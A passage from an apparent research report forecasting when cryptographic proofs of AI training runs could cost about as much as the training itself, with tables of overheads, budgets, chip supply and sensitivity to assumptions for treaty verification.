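Researchers who design verification systems aim for the top row. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want verification to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training, and Cankaya sets a limit of 10% of the hardware cost, ideally 1%. If the prover has to repeat the run, that alone costs as much as the original training, so the lowest practical limit for a full proof is probably around twice the training cost.

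No government appears to have said publicly what it would pay, but the budgets of AI companies give some idea of what a developer could afford. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending grows fourfold a year. At that quarterly rate, 5% of a year's spending is about $2 billion, almost three times the cost of a run of Grok 4's size. A 5% budget could therefore allow an overhead of almost 3 on such a run if the percentage applies to all the company's compute, or 0.05 if it applies only to the final run.

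A state that wants one inspection under a treaty might pay far more, but it would compare the price with that of other methods. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a network device of the kind Cankaya's plan relies on in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They expect developing a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Installing such devices widely and re-running the recorded work would cost more, though probably far less than the $1.4 billion in the third row.

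The most expensive alternative is to switch the chips off. Barnett regards this as a last resort for states that can't trust any monitoring, because it gives up the economic benefit of running existing models. Rented at $2 an hour, the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 would earn about $275 billion a year. If proofs were the only way to keep those chips running, spending tens of billions of dollars on proofs could be reasonable. But states would still need to monitor the chips outside the declared run before they could safely leave them on.

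States could also fully prove one randomly chosen run a year and share the cost. If proving a run cost 100 times as much as training it, and there were about 15 runs a year near the frontier, each run's share would be about seven times the average training bill. A cheater would have only a one-in-fifteen chance of facing a proof, so this would deter cheating only if the penalty were severe.

### Chips that money can't buy

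Chip supply would limit even a government with unlimited money. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI compute at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in December 2025. At an overhead of 10^4, proving 10^25 FLOP within a year would take half of that stock. That is more than the 6.1 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI used together, by the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the same overhead, proving a run of Grok 4's size in a year would take 25 times the world's stock.

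A more realistic share is 1% of the stock for a year, or 157,000 H100s. They could prove 10^25 FLOP at an overhead of about 200, or a run of Grok 4's size at an overhead of 4. If a sponsor always controls the same share of the world's chips, its supply grows about 2.5-fold a year while the largest run grows fivefold, so the overhead has to more than halve each year. Such a sponsor needs less progress than one with a fixed budget, because its spending would also rise each year.

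A government that decided after a crisis to prove a run could not quickly add computing capacity. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, and existing ones may be full. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, and that some were renewing H100 contracts through 2028. The government could requisition chips, but that would interrupt other work.

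### Proofs that arrive late

The shortage of chips also determines how long a proof takes. If a run lasts 100 days, the overhead is 100 and the prover has ten times as many chips as the developer used, the proof takes 1,000 days. By then, the largest run would be about 80 times as big if growth continued at fivefold a year. Starting the proof during training instead of afterward would save at most 100 days.

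A sponsor can sometimes get a proof sooner by starting later. Assume the sponsor spends the same amount each year and the cost of proving a FLOP falls threefold annually, because the overhead halves and chips get cheaper. A proof that would take ten years with today's chips and software would take 11 months if the sponsor first waited 2.2 years, for a total of 3.1 years. If the sponsor could start now and keep switching to better provers, the proof would be ready in 2.3 years, but pieces produced by different systems would have to fit together. Either delay might be acceptable for checking an old record under a treaty, but a developer who needed the proof before releasing a model would probably not wait that long.

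### Training that is harder to count

The compute needed for a proof also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning after pre-training, the model generates many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers can take most of the compute. In INTELLECT-2, a run by the company Prime Intellect, the machines that generated answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights, partly because the system discarded groups of answers that gave no training signal. If the declared procedure includes the rule for discarding answers, a full proof has to cover the discarded answers too.

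Generation may have a lower proving overhead than other work. It uses GPUs inefficiently because it repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory, while a prover can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. If generation runs at a tenth of a GPU's normal speed, its overhead is ten times lower. Scoring may be harder to prove, especially when it involves running code or other ordinary programs. Many systems also generate answers with weights that are two to five steps old, so the proof has to link each answer to the right version of the weights. This kind of training appears to take a growing share of compute, but the Epoch AI newsletter post finds too little public data to measure a trend.

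Models that use only some of their weights per token raise the overhead, though large batches offset part of the increase. In the earlier count of committed values, Kimi K2's trillion weights added about 210 to the overhead when a step covered 10 million tokens. With batches of 63 million tokens, which DeepSeek-V3 used, they would add about 33. The activations affect the overhead more. A model with 32 billion active weights and the usual proportions would be about 2.3 times narrower than Llama 3.1 405B, which would raise the overhead for its activations by the same factor. One run can therefore take several times as much computation to prove as another at the same legal threshold.

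## The date under different assumptions

If someone builds a training prover with the best methods of 2026 and its overhead then halves every year, by about 2035 a full proof will cost as much as the training run. That date and the others below are new calculations from the estimates in the preceding sections, not published forecasts, and all count from December 2026.

### The central case

1. The training provers that exist today have an overhead of about 10^4. One built with the methods of *Sable* and FlashProve would have an overhead of 300 to 400, so the calculation starts from 330.
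2. The sponsor will spend as much on the cryptography as the training cost, so the overhead has to fall to 1.
3. Software halves the overhead every year, and proving keeps pace with AI chips, so g is 2.
4. The wait is log(330)/log(2), or 8.4 years, which gives spring 2035.

Repeating the run costs as much as the original run, so the 2035 date applies to a sponsor willing to pay about twice the training cost in total.

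Nobody has written this prover yet, but a late start need not delay the date. If proof methods for inference keep improving, a team that starts in 2031 can use the methods available then. The date moves later only if nobody finishes by 2035. If training provers instead improve at the same rate from today's 10^4 and never catch up with inference provers, the wait is 13.3 years, until spring 2040.

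The table shows the wait in years for other starting points and rates. An overhead of 2,000 is close to what zkLLM achieved for inference in 2024, and 5×10^5 is the estimate from Baker and colleagues.

| Overhead today | Falls 1.3-fold a year | Halves every year | Falls fourfold a year | Falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | 22 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 29 | 11 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 10^4 | 35 | 13 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
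| 5×10^5 | 50 | 19 | 9.5 | 5.7 |

The starting point would matter much less if the overhead fell tenfold every year, though that is faster than any rate the evidence supports. The dates in the top and bottom rows would then be about three years apart, compared with more than ten if the overhead halved each year.

The 10^4 figure for existing provers may be too high. It rests partly on an overhead of about 1,200 for Liao and colleagues' fine-tuning proof, which assumed a text of 512 tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* has since reported times for the same prover at known lengths. On an A100, proving a step for a 13-billion-parameter model took 95 seconds for 512 tokens and 327 seconds for 2,048. Counting FLOP the same way gives overheads of about 450 and 380. That would lower the 10^4 figure to about 4,000 and bring the 2040 date forward by a little over a year. The central case doesn't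 change, because its starting point comes from inference provers.

The survey also reports that proving a fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the ordinary step. At 512 tokens, those ratios imply an ordinary step of 8.5 milliseconds. Completing a full step in that time would require about five times the A100's peak speed, so the ordinary timing can't be for a complete step. It probably covers only part of the model.

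### A fixed sum for a fixed run

A regulator might instead have $100 million to prove one run of 10^25 FLOP. With Baker and colleagues' overhead, the proof would cost $7 trillion today, 70,000 times the budget. If each year the overhead halves and the price of compute falls 1.4-fold, the cost falls 2.8-fold a year and fits the budget after about 11 years, in 2037. The 1.4-fold rate is near the slow end of Epoch AI's range for chip prices, a cautious choice because chip rental prices rose in 2026.

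If the overhead starts at 330, the proof would cost only $4.6 billion and the wait would be under four years. By then the proof, including the repeated run, would occupy about 20,000 H100s for a year. Companies already run larger clusters than that.

The next table gives dates for three combinations of inputs. The slow case starts from 10^4 and improves 1.3-fold a year, the central case starts from 330 and improves twofold, and the fast case starts from 330 and improves fourfold. In all three, compute gets 1.4 times cheaper each year and the total cost includes repeating the run.

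| Run to prove | Total budget | Slow | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any size | Twice the training cost | 2062 | 2035 | 2031 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $100 million | 2039 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | 2042 | 2033 | 2030 |
| 10^27 FLOP | $100 million | 2046 | 2036 | 2034 |
| Smallest run as capable as Grok 4 | $100 million | 2035 | 2031 | 2030 |
| Largest run of the year | $100 million | No date | No date | No date |

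In the Grok 4 row, the compute needed for the same capability is assumed to halve each year, the low end of the published estimates.

Better cryptography changes the date less for the largest of the fixed runs. Training with 10^27 FLOP costs $1.4 billion today, and so does repeating the run. Even if the cryptography were free, compute prices would have to fall 14-fold to bring that cost down to $100 million, which would take almost eight years. The central and fast dates for this run are therefore only two years apart.

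The earliest dates also depend on how quickly someone can write the prover. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow about three years for a proof of concept of their own design, which checks only samples. Producing a full proof by 2029 would mean doing harder work in less time.

### Which input moves the date most

The following table shows the wait in years when one input of the central case changes at a time. The last row uses the fixed budget of $100 million, because the size of the run does not affect the wait when the budget is a share of the training cost.

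| Input | Favourable value | Wait | Unfavourable value | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Fixed point | 8.4 | Exact floating point | 34 | 26 |
| Software rate | 4 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 22 | 18 |
| Budget for cryptography | 100 times training | 1.7 | 5% of training | 12.7 or no date | 11 or more |
| Starting overhead | 60 | 5.9 | 10^5 | 16.6 | 11 |
| Hardware rate | 1.5 | 5.3 | 0.75 | 14.3 | 9 |
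| Size of the run | 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 | 10^27 FLOP | 9.2 | 5 |

The date depends most on the arithmetic used, but that is largely a choice, because a developer can train in whole numbers or a verifier can accept a proof about a close copy of the run. The budget is also a choice. The most important unknown is how quickly software improves, which nobody can choose.

The order of the next three inputs is less certain, because they change the date by similar amounts and those amounts depend on the ranges chosen. The low starting overhead of 60 is the estimate from *Sable*'s committed values, without the fivefold allowance for higher precision and compression. The high value of 10^5 applies if training provers start at the top of the earlier range and the newer methods don't reduce their overhead. If the high value were Baker and colleagues' 5×10^5, the starting overhead would make a difference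 of 13 years and rank above the budget.

How much an error in the starting overhead moves the date depends on how fast the overhead falls. If it halves every year, a tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 years. At the slow rate, a factor of 1.3 per year, the same error moves the date by almost nine years. At the fast rate, a factor of 4 per year, the shift is less than two years. Better measurements of today's overhead are therefore most useful to someone who expects slow progress.

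### Exact floating-point arithmetic

A proof that reproduces every rounding in the GPU's floating-point arithmetic has an overhead of about 2×10^10. If that overhead halves every year, a frontier-scale run could be proved this way in 34 years, in 2061. Such a proof gains little from the shortcuts that made *Sable* and FlashProve fast, because those shortcuts depend on exact sums.

Using either end of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' range of 50 to 150 constraints per multiply-add moves the date by less than a year. Proving speed matters more. Their estimate of a million constraints per second is based on a general-purpose zkVM, while *Sable* handles about 1.4 billion committed values per second. If a floating-point prover reached that speed and each constraint needed only one value, the overhead would be about 1.4×10^7 and the date would move to 2050. That is probably too optimistic, since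 a constraint often involves several values.

A verifier could instead accept a proof that each matrix product in the real run was correct to within rounding error. This would take up to 121 times as much work as ordinary fixed point, which would bring the overhead to about 40,000 and the date to 2042. Training in whole numbers would keep the 2035 date if a frontier model still learned well. It might cost the developer the equivalent of one more training run, which is little to spend to avoid a 26-year delay.

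### Combinations that give no date

Proving never becomes practical if both rates are low, even when neither is extreme by itself. If software improves 1.3-fold a year while AI chips improve by a third relative to provers, the combined factor is 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975, so the overhead rises by about 2.5% a year.

A budget smaller than one training run, such as Cankaya's 10% limit, also gives no date if the prover has to repeat the run. The formula gives 2038 for that limit, but that date applies only if the prover captures the intermediate values during training.

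If chip rents stayed at $2 an hour, $100 million would never pay for a full proof of a 10^26 FLOP run, because just repeating the run would cost $140 million. The same budget would still eventually cover a full proof of a 10^25 FLOP run, but in 2032 instead of 2030.

No fixed budget would cover a proof of each year's largest training run for long. Training compute grows fivefold a year while the price of compute falls only 1.4-fold, so the cost of repeating the largest run rises 3.6-fold a year. Even if the proof overhead fell sixfold a year, the total bill would drop from about $230 billion to $80 billion in 2029 and then start to rise. A sponsor would need more than $80 billion to buy a proof, and would have a few years to do so before the bill exceeded its budget.

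Progress could also stop before the overhead reaches the budget. Better code could make *Sable* at most 2.5 times faster within its present design. If training provers gained only that much, the overhead would stop falling at about 130. A sponsor willing to pay 100 times the training cost would then never get a proof, rather than getting one in 2028 as the formula gives. With a fixed budget of $100 million, a proof of 10^25 FLOP would still become affordable as compute got cheaper, but in 2035 instead of 2030.

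One slow component can have a similar effect. In the tests of Liao and colleagues' prover in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, lookups took 27–39% of the proving time. If everything else became instant but lookups got no faster, the proof would be only 2.6 to 3.7 times faster. *A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML* (Jo, 2026) argues that the structure of an activation function can't reduce the work of proving each lookup. If the argument is right, designers can't solve the problem by choosing a more convenient function. They could still use fewer lookups or run them on faster hardware, so the argument doesn't set a lower limit on the total overhead.

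### Gains that overlap

Multiplying the high software rate of 4 by the high hardware rate of 1.5 gives a sixfold improvement each year and a date in early 2030. That date is probably too early even if each rate is right on its own, because the software and hardware gains may apply to the same work.

Suppose a proof takes 100 seconds, half of which is spent on commitments. New software that halves the work of committing would make the proof 1.33 times faster, and a chip that commits ten times faster would make the original proof 1.82 times faster. Using both would cut the total to 52.5 seconds, a gain of 1.9 times, because the other half of the proof still takes 50 seconds. Multiplying the two separate gains gives 2.42, or 41 seconds, which is too optimistic because the software has already removed half the work that the chip speeds up.

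Part of the historical fourfold annual improvement came from moving away from 256-bit numbers. A training prover that starts at 330 has already made that change, so a forecast that combines 330 with a rate of 4 assumes, as the fast case does, that new discoveries will bring gains of the same size.

Prices per proof fall both when software improves and when chips get cheaper, so multiplying their trend by the trend in chip prices counts the chips twice. The prices may also be unreliable. Ethproofs, an Ethereum Foundation team that tracks proofs of blocks, acknowledges in its 2026 roadmap that its cost figures rely on "stale cloud pricing".

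Faster hardware may not speed up a single proof in proportion. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) observe in *zkComposer* that proving time for neural-network inference doesn't fall much as the number of threads rises, so a chip with more parallel units could sit partly idle. This should matter less for training, where a prover can work on many steps at once, but each machine then needs enough memory for the part it proves.

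### Why a constant rate is a weak guide

The best evidence for the software rate is one pair of inference provers about two and a half years apart. The central case extrapolates the trend over a period more than three times as long, and the exact floating-point case over one almost 14 times as long. The fitted rate is 2.7 or 4, depending on whether zkLLM is dated to the start or the end of 2024. With a starting value of 330, that difference alone moves the date by 20 months.

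The evidence is also about inference, and a fast method for the forward pass may not work as well for gradients and optimiser updates. The central rate of 2 depends on a further guess that half of past progress came from one-time gains.

A gradual slowdown could delay the date by years or prevent it from ever arriving. Suppose the overhead halves in the first year and each later year brings 10% fewer halvings than the year before. The central estimate of the wait then rises from 8.4 years to 17, and the date moves to 2044. If each year brings 15% fewer, total progress never exceeds 6.7 halvings, so the overhead levels off at about 3 and a proof never takes as little computation as training. Progress in the first two or three years would be almost the same in all these cases, so a few more years of good results would not show which one is correct.

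The date could also come earlier than forecast. The move to small numbers and hashes made proving much faster within a few years, and another such change could do the same. The formulas are more useful for working out what rate a forecast requires than for predicting a particular year two or three decades ahead.

### What each view has to assume

It is easiest to argue that full proofs will stay out of reach when there is a deadline. For a full proof to cost no more than training plus the repeated run within five years, the overhead would have to fall 3.2-fold every year from 330. That is much faster than the central rate, so a government negotiating an agreement for 2031 has good reason to plan without full proofs.

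The claim that proofs will never be affordable needs stronger assumptions than the claim that they won't be by a given date. Proofs will still be too expensive in 2050 for a sponsor who will pay twice the training cost only if the overhead has fallen by less than 1.3-fold a year on average, nobody has written the prover, the sponsor insists on exact floating point, or progress has stopped with the overhead still above the budget. A high overhead today is not enough, because even an overhead of 5×10^5 would fall to 1 by 2045 if it halved every year.

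For costs to fall far enough, several conditions must all hold. Someone has to build a prover for the complete backward pass of a large language model with current methods, and the verifier has to accept fixed-point arithmetic. The overhead then has to keep halving for eight years, and the sponsor has to pay about twice the training cost. To cover the largest run each year, the budget must also grow with the cost of training. Replacing fixed point with a check on each floating-point product delays the date by about seven years, and starting from today's provers delays it by five.

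The 36-month estimate from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does not support this view. For a full fixed-point proof to take no more compute than training by mid-2029, the overhead would have to fall from 330 by a factor of about 10 each year. For an exact floating-point proof, it would have to fall by a factor of about 13,000 each year.

Whether proving less is enough depends mainly on how much of the run a cheater has to falsify. If 1% of Llama 3.1 405B's steps were false, a 95% chance of catching the developer would take about 9% of the training compute, assuming that proving a step takes 330 times as much compute as running it. That would fit a 10% budget as soon as the prover existed. If the verifier also wanted a check on each floating-point product, the audit would take about ten times as much compute as training and would not fit the same budget until 2033.

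A swap of models spread over 125 steps is harder to catch. Auditing for it at 10% of the training cost requires an overhead of about 4, which the central case reaches in 2033. If a single false step is enough for the cheat to succeed, sampling saves little and the dates for full proofs apply. Every such audit also needs records fixed in advance and an independent way, such as a network device, to check that they belong to the real run.

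If the verifier only wants to know how well the finished model performs, not how the developer trained it, none of this progress is needed. A loss proof like the one in *zkLLMPoT* should already be affordable.
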